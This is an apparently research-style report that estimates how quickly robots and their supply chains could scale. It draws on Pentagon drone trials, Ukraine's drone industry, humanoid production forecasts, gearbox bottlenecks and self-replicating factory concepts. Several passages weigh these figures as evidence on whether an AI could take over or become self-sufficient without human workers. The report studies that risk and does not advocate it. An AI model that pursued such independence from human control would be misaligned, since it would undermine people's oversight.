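The second Gauntlet, held in Colorado in August 2026, was harder than the first. Companies had to find and hit targets 15 km away or in close combat, partly at night. Soldiers had four days to get used to each system, according to plans in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. The organisers also planned continuous jamming, but ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* describes separate lanes for electronic warfare, so some of the long-distance flights may not have faced jamming.

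The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the programme, announced that soldiers had flown 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 types that flew the long-distance test reached 15 km. Officials contrasted this with the 24% from the first round.

The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the 24% counts individual drones and the new figure counts types. A type could count as a success if just one of its drones got through. Suppose each of the 11 types made 20 long-distance flights and every flight still had a 24% chance of success. The chance that a given type would get at least one drone through is 1 − 0.76^20, or 99.6%, and the chance that all 11 would is about 96%. The drones probably became more reliable, since they had to fly further, but the announcement doesn't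 show by how much. The Defense Innovation Unit also has an interest in showing that its programme works.

Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-distance part of the Pentagon's drone competition, and Neros won the close-combat part. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports orders of 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial. Neros says its winning drone has terminal guidance, and Perennial says its drones achieved "precise, autonomous engagement" under difficult conditions, but both companies want more orders and so have a reason to promote their drones.

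Their success is consistent with the idea that terminal guidance helps, but the scoring may also have favoured them. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the organisers planned to give more credit for autonomous features in the second round, so a drone could rank higher partly for having the software, whether or not it produced more hits. Skycutter fell to fourth in the long-distance ranking within six months of winning the first Gauntlet. Changed rules and new competitors could explain the drop just as well as an ageing design.

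The jamming side has published even less. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company that supplied jammers for the second Gauntlet, says the jammers suppressed drones. Martyshchenko notes that the company has not disclosed how many drones it stopped, which models, or what share of its attempts worked.

### What drones can tell us about factory robots

A factory is in many ways an easier place for robots to work than a battlefield. Nobody jams the robots or disguises the parts, and engineers can control the lighting and put markers on the floor. In Jajcay's figures, jamming and interference caused at least 37 of every 100 flights to fail. Excluding those 37, 43 of the remaining 63 flights succeeded, or 68%. People who expect robots to improve quickly can fairly argue that autonomy would work better indoors than it does in combat.

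But a 68% success rate would still be far too low for a factory. Most of the remaining failures had ordinary causes, such as warheads that didn't explode, dead batteries and pilots who missed. The rate is low partly because Ukrainian workshops build FPV drones from the cheapest parts they can find, and a factory owner would pay for better ones.

An army can accept a failure rate that would usually bankrupt a factory, because each drone is cheap and flies only once. Russia's Shahed drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, which relies on data from Ukraine's air force. The air force has an interest in showing that its defences work. Even at this low hit rate, CSIS considers the Shahed the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's long-range arsenal. At about $35,000 per drone, a 10% hit rate would mean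 a cost of about $350,000 per hit.

The difference in running time matters even more. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of a mechanical fault during a 15-minute flight. That would be excellent at the front, where a quarter of drones can't take off. But a factory robot with the same fault rate, running day and night, would break down about once a day. To run for a year between faults, it would have to be about 350 times as reliable. We can learn almost nothing from drone hit rates about whether a machine can run that long, because few strike drones fly long enough to wear out.

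Cotra and others who think software is the main obstacle can fairly conclude that cheap cameras and small computers are enough for at least one physical task in a disorderly place. They can also point to Skydio, which fixed a serious weakness within about two years. But this evidence doesn't show that a robot able to do a task once could keep doing it for ten years or repair another robot.

Lee can fairly say that the faults were often mechanical. A catapult, a rotor and an engine all failed at well-funded companies with good engineers, and better AI in the drone would not have fixed any of them. People also did all the work of diagnosing the faults, collecting new data and redesigning the machines, which a self-sufficient AI would have to do itself. But Lee can't infer from the hit rates that factory robots will fail as often as drones, because drones aren't designed to last and no enemy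 is trying to disable factory robots.

Combat evidence is more relevant than factory evidence to whether an AI could take over, because machines under its control would face jamming, decoys and constant changes in tactics if people resisted. Drones can keep attacking under these conditions, but their advantage may fade within months unless somebody keeps improving them. An AI without its own factories would need human engineers and workers to supply the improved machines.

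Reusable drones would be a better guide to durability. Eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, took part in the Pentagon's first competition for reusable bomber drones, held in Michigan in November 2026, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. If the organisers published how many flights each drone completed between repairs and how many hours of human work each repair took, researchers could compare the figures directly with factory maintenance records.

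## How fast robots and their factories could be produced

Even if engineers built a robot that could do most factory work for years, AI systems couldn't rely on robots until manufacturers had made many millions of them. Denain and Rivière estimate how long that might take if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, with nearly unlimited demand and no shortage of money. In their main scenario, this happens at the end of 2027, a date they chose to make the timing concrete. They compare robots with other products that factories had to make quickly, then look at which buildings, workers or parts would run short.

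### Current production

The table shows their estimates for 2025. The doubling times refer to yearly output and come from the trend since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

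Humanoid production has the shortest doubling time, but that pace is a poor guide to future output. If it continued, the world would make about 65 million humanoids in 2031. A company can go from making 500 robots a year to 1,000 by hiring a few more people, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new factories and suppliers. Laboratories and publicity departments buy most humanoids, and their demand is limited. Denain and Rivière still count the trend as weak evidence that production could grow quickly, partly because manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines. They trust the figure for quadrupeds more because companies buy those robots for inspection and security work. The cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

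Installations of industrial robots, most of which are arms, are still growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR)'s *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025, up 11%, and forecasts 806,000 in 2029. At the forecast rate, annual installations would take more than nine years to double. Shipments of service robots for businesses, such as those that move goods around warehouses, grew faster, rising 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026).

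Humanoid production kept up its pace in early 2026, although the counts differ widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That is a doubling time of just over six months. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of an industry body who put the figure above 40,000. The two highest counts come from industry groups. The two research firms also differ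 by about 15% on Agibot's shipments, so they may be using different definitions.

It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from useful work. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70% of shipments were for industrial and commercial uses, but Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to take up to five years to overtake entertainment, research and data collection as the main source of growth. Chinese regulators have questioned whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real commercial demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*.

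Unitree, the second-largest maker, shipped at least 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026. It had shipped 4,200 in all of 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Yet its revenue rose only 56% in the first nine months of 2026, so its humanoids probably got cheaper or sales of its other products grew more slowly.

### Past demand shocks

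Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly increased demand for a complex product. The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after the shock, and the doubling time at the later rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
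| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |

In the cases considered most comparable, the shock multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. The figure for synthetic rubber is well above that range because the US had almost no such industry beforehand, and building one still took four years. The figure for drones is below the range, which is odd for a product that was once made in small workshops and is now produced at a rate of more than two million a year. The drone figure is close to the trend for drones of all kinds, so it may include many civilian ones.

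Quadruped robot output doubles every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Applying the same multipliers of 1.4 to 2.2 would raise that to 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. For mature types of robot, Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months. Robot arms could take up to 20 months, because their output currently grows only 9% a year.

This method is rough. It assumes that a shock speeds up a fast-growing industry in proportion, although that industry may already have made the easy improvements. Governments at war could also order car factories to make tanks, which a robot company can't do. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would spend more to remove obstacles. Denain and Rivière don't know which effect would be larger.

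For humanoid robots, they assume that growth slows before the shock and output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime-style growth would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year.

### Factories and workers

Robot output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory could be ready in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but manufacturers could convert an existing car plant in six to 10 months.

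Tesla has since tested that last estimate. It built its final Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and announced in October that it had started making its Optimus humanoid on high-volume lines in the same space, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). So the conversion took less than six months, although Tesla describes the line as being in its "initial ramp" and hasn't said how many robots it has made.

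Tesla's weekly output of Optimus robots rose from a few dozen in the second quarter to several hundred in August, according to a report by The Information cited in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. At 300 a week, Tesla would make about 16,000 a year, as many humanoids as the world made in 2025. Most of the Optimus robots are for Tesla's own testing, training and data collection.

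Tesla's managers reportedly want to make more than 1,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). To go from the first target to the second, Tesla would have to double output every 2.8 months, about twice as fast as the fastest-growing wartime industry in the table.

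A single factory can grow faster than a whole industry, especially if the machines are already in place. Musk says most of the equipment needed to build a million robots a year is already in Fremont, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. But he expects growth to be slow at first. Lambert describes fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that can't maintain quality at high volume. These problems suggest a new factory could be ready well before it had enough good parts to run at full speed.

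Finding workers should be easier. RoboFab, a factory owned by the American company Agility, has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60% of that number, which would be about as many robots per square foot as car plants make cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large Tesla factories. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, judging by battery and car plants.

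The staffing figure may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so its assumed output is a projection. Either way, the world could find enough workers, because China and the US each employ many millions of people in manufacturing and most of the jobs don't require advanced skills.

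### The gearbox limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Other parts would run short sooner. Today's supply of torque sensors, which measure the twisting force in a joint, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

The tightest limit comes from reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs. The typical humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six, so the limit is

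3,000,000 reducers a year ÷ 6 reducers per robot = 500,000 robots a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, also limit production to 500,000 robots a year, since factories make 2 million reducers a year and each robot needs four. The real limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. Still, 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers in general aren't yet holding the industry back. But if Optimus used six planetary reducers per robot, Tesla would need over 6 million a year to meet Musk's target of 20,000 robots a week, which is twice what the world makes now.

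Better hands could considerably lower the limit on robot production because they may need more strain wave reducers, compact gearboxes that fit into wrists and fingers. The calculation above assumes a fairly simple robot with about 12 reducers, and factories make about 12 million reducers a year. The next table shows how many robots that supply would allow if hands needed more of them.

| Strain wave reducers per robot | Robots a year |
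|---|---|
| 12 (simple hands) | 1,000,000 |
| 24 | 500,000 |
| 56 (22 more for each hand) | 214,000 |
| 112 (50 more for each hand) | 107,000 |

Better hands make no difference up to 24 reducers per robot, because the planetary reducers run out first. The third row corresponds to a hand with 22 joints, like the one in Google DeepMind's tests, if each joint had its own reducer. It also triples the total number of reducers per robot, which Denain and Rivière consider possible. The last row uses their estimate that Tesla's current hand has about 50 actuators (motors or other devices that produce movement).

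These are only illustrations. Designers can connect several joints to one motor, and existing factories may not be able to mass-produce reducers small enough for fingers. Many early buyers may also manage with simple grippers. But if Brooks and Lee are right that useful robots need much better hands, the first really capable humanoids may be harder to mass-produce than the robots on sale today.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they require accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a sudden surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. That increase would be enough for 5 to 15 million simple humanoids a year, or only about 2 to 6 million robots if each needed 56 strain wave reducers.

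Trade barriers could slow production further. The US banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts in July 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). If the ban covers reducers, American companies can't rely on the Chinese factories that are expanding fastest.

### Robot output by the end of 2030

The table shows what Denain and Rivière think the world could be making each year by the end of 2030 if the demand shock came three years earlier.

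| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by past demand shocks because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding reducer production, leaving about two years of rapid growth. Producing more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need to have simple hands.

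Forecasts that don't assume a sudden leap in ability are much lower. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months. JPMorgan expects Unitree to sell 111,000 humanoids in 2028, or 21% of the world market, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. That implies about 530,000 worldwide, so the market would reach half a million two years earlier than Smart Analytics Global expects. JPMorgan had previously forecast only 41,000 for Unitree, but with an 8% share, so the implied world total was almost the same.

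Denain and Rivière released a series of questions on the future of robotics with the forecasting site Metaculus. An older Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), covers only robots sold for housework. In October 2025, forecasters expected a total of 3.47 million to be sold before 2031. If shipments grew steadily between Smart Analytics Global's two figures, manufacturers would ship only about 1.1 million humanoids for all purposes from 2026 to 2030. The Metaculus forecasters therefore expected much faster growth, though there were only 23 of them.

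### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots that could help make more robots, and AI capable enough to direct the whole effort. They think both would speed up the expansion, but that robots could not make much difference until the first few waves of production had put enough of them to work.

Robots would probably help more by shortening construction, running reducer factories through the night or installing new machine tools than by assembling other robots. If 120,000 people can make 10 million humanoids a year, replacing them would free very little labour. In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected robots to do this on their own by August 2030. However, assembling a computer from finished parts is far easier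 than making the parts, and the supply of parts would limit robot production.

Binder's forecast includes robot labour from the start. In his model, with factories running day and night, the robot population passes 20 million about four years after AI learns to do all human work and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Binder's figure is much higher than 5 to 10 million a year, but it covers all the robots in use rather than one year's production. If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 5 or 10 million at the end of 2030, and then doubled the next year, manufacturers would have made about 12 to 22 million robots in the four years after the shock. The true total would be lower because production would start slowly, but Binder's figure is close to the top of this range. His figure also includes robot arms and self-driving excavators.

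The two estimates differ more in their assumptions than in their early numbers. In Binder's model, a planner moves steel, machinery and construction workers to wherever they produce the most growth, and the 71 industries are too broad to show a shortage of one kind of gearbox, so early growth in the model is probably too fast. Denain and Rivière count the gearboxes but assume that robots don't help make them, so their estimate is probably too low once large numbers of robots are at work.

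After the first few years, robot production would depend more on the rest of the economy. If output doubled every year from 10 million a year at the end of 2030, it would reach 320 million a year five years later. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, those robots would cost $9.6 trillion a year, more than three times what all US manufacturing added to the economy in 2022. That growth couldn't continue unless mines, steelworks and power stations grew too, and people alone would struggle to expand them fast enough. Binder's later numbers therefore depend on robots doing most of that work.

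Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype to 100 million affordable robots. If output reached 1.5 to 10 million a year three years after the demand shock, as estimated above, and then doubled annually, manufacturers would have made 100 million robots six to nine years after the shock. But Lee starts counting from an expensive, fragile prototype, whereas the demand shock could happen only once there was a robot that companies wanted to buy. If engineers needed five or ten years to make the prototype cheap and reliable, both estimates could be right.

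## What wartime drone production shows about supply chains

Ukraine made no more than about 5,000 drones in 2022 and at least four million in 2025. It did this during a war and mostly without large factories, so its record is a useful check on forecasts of how fast robots could multiply. The record also shows which parts a country can learn to make within a few years and which it still has to buy abroad.

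### Output since 2022

The table shows the most common estimates of yearly output next to some lower ones. The common estimate for 2022 comes from Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, which combines customs data with a survey of 30 manufacturers. The common estimates for later years come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The lower estimates come from Interfax-Ukraine (2025) for 2022 and 2024, Georgetown Security Studies Review for 2023, and Kyiv Post for 2026.

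| Year | Common estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | 1,200 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 600,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | – |
| 2026 | 7 million (planned) | 5–6 million |

Some of the differences depend on who ordered the drones. Interfax-Ukraine's figures leave out those that charities, city councils and military units bought directly.

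Estimates for 2026 vary widely. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make eight to nine million FPV drones alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The increase reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is in deliveries to the ministry's own procurement agency, which were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. If total output had grown that much, Ukraine would make about 15 million drones in 2026, twice as many as it plans. The agency is probably buying drones that others used to buy.

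Ukraine's drone output rose at least 160-fold from 2022 to 2023, but much of the increase came from assembling drones in Ukraine instead of abroad. Ukraine imported about 530,000 drones in 2022, nearly all from China. In 2023 it made more than it imported, so its total supply was between 0.8 and 1.6 million drones, or 1.5 to 3 times the 2022 total.

Later growth is a better guide. Output doubled in about eight months between 2023 and 2024, and in 14 months between 2024 and 2025. The plan for 2026 implies a doubling time of 15 months, and the independent estimates imply 21 to 37 months. Growth is slowing, but for two years human workers roughly matched the pace that Davidson and Hadshar expect from automated factories.

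Almost all of these drones need a pilot, and only about 0.5% of the 2024 total were AI-enhanced.

Production might have grown even faster with more money. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claims that the country could make more than eight million FPV drones a year. The army was due to receive three million in 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). Just Security puts the cost at $300 to $400 per drone, so eight million would cost about $2.4 to $3.2 billion. But officials who want allies to pay for drones have a reason to quote a high capacity, and Ukraine could make that many only if enough parts kept arriving.

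### Workshops and hand work

The Snake Island Institute counted seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. If 500 firms made the 2.2 million drones produced in 2024, each made an average of 12 a day. Many were small workshops that made flight controllers or wiring in small batches and sold them directly to army brigades. Firms that already made plastic or aluminium goods started making drone frames.

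The government helped by dropping taxes and customs duties on imported drones and parts in 2023. For a time, cities could also return part of the income tax they collected to brigades registered there, which spent it on drones. Because soldiers dealt directly with the makers, a workshop could learn within days what had failed at the front.

People still do much of the work by hand. DroneXL (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes dozens of workers in headlamps soldering circuit boards in a basement. Military units also run workshops that replace video transmitters, test other controllers and adapt to Russian jamming every week, according to a study of Ukraine's parts makers by Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues for the Snake Island Institute and IRON, an industry group. Some steps use specialised machines, such as those that wind and test motors, but the institute's survey of the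 industry describes no drone plant that runs with only a few workers.

Labour is probably too small a cost to worry about. If assembling and testing a drone took three hours, four million drones would take 12 million hours, the yearly work of about 6,000 people. A country at war can find 6,000 people more easily than it can design an automated factory for a product that changes every few weeks.

Government policy also shows how much the industry relies on workers. One Ukrainian programme pays part of the cost of new machinery for parts makers, but only if they create at least five jobs. Parts makers complain that, without state contracts, they struggle to get the official status that helps firms protect their staff from the draft.

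Large new plants may need less manual work, but company announcements are weak evidence that they do. When Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio in January 2025, it promised tens of thousands of systems a year and about 4,000 jobs. An output of 50,000 systems a year would be 12 or 13 per worker, though many of the systems would be far larger than an FPV drone. Judging the plant would require knowing how many systems it has produced and how many hours of human work each one took.

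### Where the parts come from

An FPV drone consists of a frame, motors, a battery, a camera, radio equipment and electronics that keep it stable. Savchii and colleagues estimated what share of each part in Ukrainian drones came from Ukrainian manufacturers in late 2025. The figures are approximate because they rely on manufacturers' reports of their own output.

| Part | Made in Ukraine | What its makers still import |
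|---|---|---|
| Frames | 85% | Carbon fibre, mostly from China |
| Radio control links | 70% | Up to half of the components, from China |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Up to half of the components, from China |
| Flight and motor controllers | 25% | Circuit boards, mostly from China, and chips |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Sensors and lenses, from China or Europe |
| Motors | 12% | Magnets and bearings, almost all from China |

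Ukrainian firms assemble battery packs but import the cells, most often from China and sometimes from South Korea or Taiwan. Ordinary daylight cameras come almost entirely from abroad.

Drone motors show how long it takes to replace an import. Ukraine had no drone motor makers in 2023. A start-up called Motor-G spent a year and a half developing a motor, began mass production in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by the autumn of 2025. Its factory may be the largest drone motor factory in Europe. But a drone typically needs four motors, so Motor-G could supply only about 25,000 drones a month, when Ukraine was making over 200,000.

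Motor-G also imports its magnets. Drone motors use magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, because cheaper magnets are too weak for their weight. The Snake Island Institute writes that China refines 98% of the world's rare earths and makes over 80% of these magnets. Ukraine has rare-earth deposits, but they lie in territory Russia occupies and would be very expensive to mine.

Even a simple part can be a weak point in a supply chain. Many drones use a cheap chip that displays the speed and battery level over the pilot's video. Only China makes it, because the market is too small to interest chip companies in other countries. Alternatives exist, but they cost much more and are harder to build in.

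These layers make it difficult to measure closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. If Ukrainian firms made 75% of a drone's parts by value, but half the value of those parts was imported material, Ukraine would be making only 37.5% of the drone's parts by value. The share would fall further if the calculation included the machines that wind the motors.

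### What happened when China restricted exports

DJI, the Chinese company that makes the most popular small drones, stopped selling to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. China's government began requiring export licences for some drone parts in September 2023. A year later it restricted many more, including motors, cameras, radio modules and flight controllers, and in April 2025 it also restricted some rare earths and magnets.

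Some components had tripled in price by February 2024, and 40% of the manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute's survey reported delays from China. Firms bought through intermediaries in countries such as Poland and Vietnam instead of directly from China. One drone maker said this added only 1 to 2% to prices and that the delays were the bigger problem. In October 2025, a co-founder of IRON said China had also blocked the routes through Poland and the Baltic states, according to Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route*.

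Ukraine nevertheless made nearly twice as many drones in 2025 as in 2024, so the industry could cope with restrictions of this kind. But parts kept arriving, directly or through other countries, so this growth is weak evidence of how the industry would fare under a complete embargo. Trent Emeneker, who leads the Pentagon team that approves drones for military use, thought China could shut down the drone industry worldwide for a year, the Kyiv Independent reports.

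Russia depends on the same suppliers but has had better access to them. In August 2025 China exported 528,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia and 116 km to Ukraine, according to *China sharply increased drone component exports to Russia since late spring*, which summarises a Washington Post analysis of Chinese customs data. The head of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy says a Chinese motor supplier suddenly had spare capacity for him because its large Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. Moving a production line is much quicker than learning to build one, but somebody else must already have built it.

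### Drones without Chinese parts

DroneXL reports that by March 2026 Ukraine could make drones with no components imported from China. AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, published in October, reports that Ukraine can't entirely stop relying on Chinese suppliers. Both can be true, because making some drones without Chinese components is far easier than making millions. RBC-Ukraine adds that manufacturers were still importing batteries, carbon and some other materials.

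The available figures on Chinese dependence seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things:

- China's direct share of imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data that AP cites.
- Chinese parts could still make up as much as 40% of the total at some companies in June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026).
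- Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the large drone maker TAF Industries, said that Ukraine depended on China for about 85% of the parts in simple FPV drones, as Soha's *Điểm trùng hợp giữa drone Nga và Ukraine* reports.
- Vyriy says that 70 to 80% of its components are now Ukrainian, whereas three years ago nearly 90% were Chinese.

The fall to 28% probably overstates the change, because AP notes that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. The share can also fall more than the amount spent if total spending is growing. If spending on imported parts had tripled since early 2024, 28% of the new total would be almost as much as 90% of the old one.

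Yakovenko told AP that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60% price increase would cut the number of drones by only 37.5%. A 60% cut would therefore mean that Western suppliers couldn't make enough parts at any price.

An executive at the camera maker Odd Systems estimates in UA.News' *China's share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%* that Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year and Ukraine needs about four million. Europe's entire output would meet only about 15% of Ukraine's need.

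Elsewhere the obstacle is price. A Chinese transistor for a motor controller costs 20 to 30 cents, while a Western one costs $1 to $1.50. Ukraine's tax rules further disadvantaged local parts makers, who paid value-added tax on imported magnets and other materials while finished components entered the country tax-free. Almost all the parts makers whom Savchii and colleagues interviewed said they could produce more if drone makers ordered more. But drone makers wanted lower prices and large, guaranteed deliveries, which small firms can't offer until they get large orders.

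Ukraine could probably make far more of its own frames, radios and motors if it had to. But making magnets, battery cells and chips requires entire industries that Ukraine doesn't have.

### The same problem in the US and Europe

Richer countries depend on China for many of the same parts. In October 2024 China banned its companies from supplying Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Although Skydio was well funded, it couldn't quickly replace its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to its customers, including the US military.

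In April 2026 the European Commission let Ukraine use an EU loan to buy drones in which more than 35% of the components, by value, come from outside approved countries. CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance* reports that Ukrainian and European manufacturers could not meet Ukraine's needs in time. The EU had imposed the 35% limit to support European industry, and it made the exception about two months after setting up the loan.

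New rare-earth mines won't help soon. One of Europe's most promising projects, in Norway, is not due to operate at full scale until 2030. The US made about 100,000 combat drones a year when Ukraine was making four million, according to Euromaidan Press. Expanding American production to Ukraine's scale would therefore add a great deal to demand for magnets and battery cells.

### What carries over to other robots

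Ukraine's output is strong evidence that production of a simple machine can double about once a year without purpose-built factories, but it is weaker evidence about humanoid robots. Chinese factories were already making drone motors, cameras and batteries for hobbyists and film-makers, so Ukrainian workshops could buy the difficult parts and assemble them. Nobody has such a large supply of precision gearboxes or robot hands. Factory robots also have to last for years, while a workshop can sell a drone that flies only once.

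Dependence on imports would matter less for AI systems that controlled factories everywhere, because the world as a whole makes everything that goes into a drone, including the magnets that Ukraine lacks and China produces. But Ukraine's experience does show how hard it is to rebuild part of a supply chain, even for a government with a strong motive, skilled engineers and foreign money. Frames took a year or two, and after about three years of mass drone production, motors had reached only 12%. This suggests that an AI would struggle if it had to start again from a small stock of equipment or controlled only part of the world.

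The drone industry's reliance on people is more directly relevant to whether AI systems could be self-sufficient. Ukraine's industry grew quickly because it could add workers, who needed little training and could switch to a new design within days. Robots that could solder, test and repair as flexibly might expand production just as fast, but Ukraine's growth isn't evidence of this, because people did the work. The industry also relied on people abroad to make its imported parts. Automating every workshop in Ukraine would still leave human workers in the Chinese magnet plants and in the mines that supply them.

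## Whether machines could run the whole supply chain, from mine to chip

The world's mines, refineries and factories together produce every part of every machine they use, so their closure is 100%, but people work at almost every step. Engineers have long asked whether a set of machines could supply itself without people, and they found early on that the last few parts are the hardest to produce.

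### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

One old objection is that a machine can't copy itself because it would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the growth rate in Binder's model, found a way around this. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe the imaginary machine he used. It sits in a store of spare parts, carries a tape of instructions, and works as follows:

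1. It picks up a part and checks whether this is the one the tape calls for next. If not, it puts the part back and tries another.
2. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine, whose tape is still blank.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

The tape describes the machine but doesn't have to describe itself, because in the last step the machine copies it without interpreting it.

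Somebody must already have made all the motors, switches and frames in the store. If those parts are advanced enough, copying becomes trivial. A robot that only has to push a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot could be said to have reproduced. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) mentions a robot from 2003 that was not far from this. It assembled a copy of itself in 135 seconds, but from ready-made modules. A claim of self-reproduction therefore means little unless we know where the parts came from.

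### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team sketched a factory that would make its parts from lunar soil. A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed" containing mining robots, a chemical plant, machine shops, assembly robots and solar panels. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components a year. If each factory then built one copy of itself every year, there would be 512 after ten working years.

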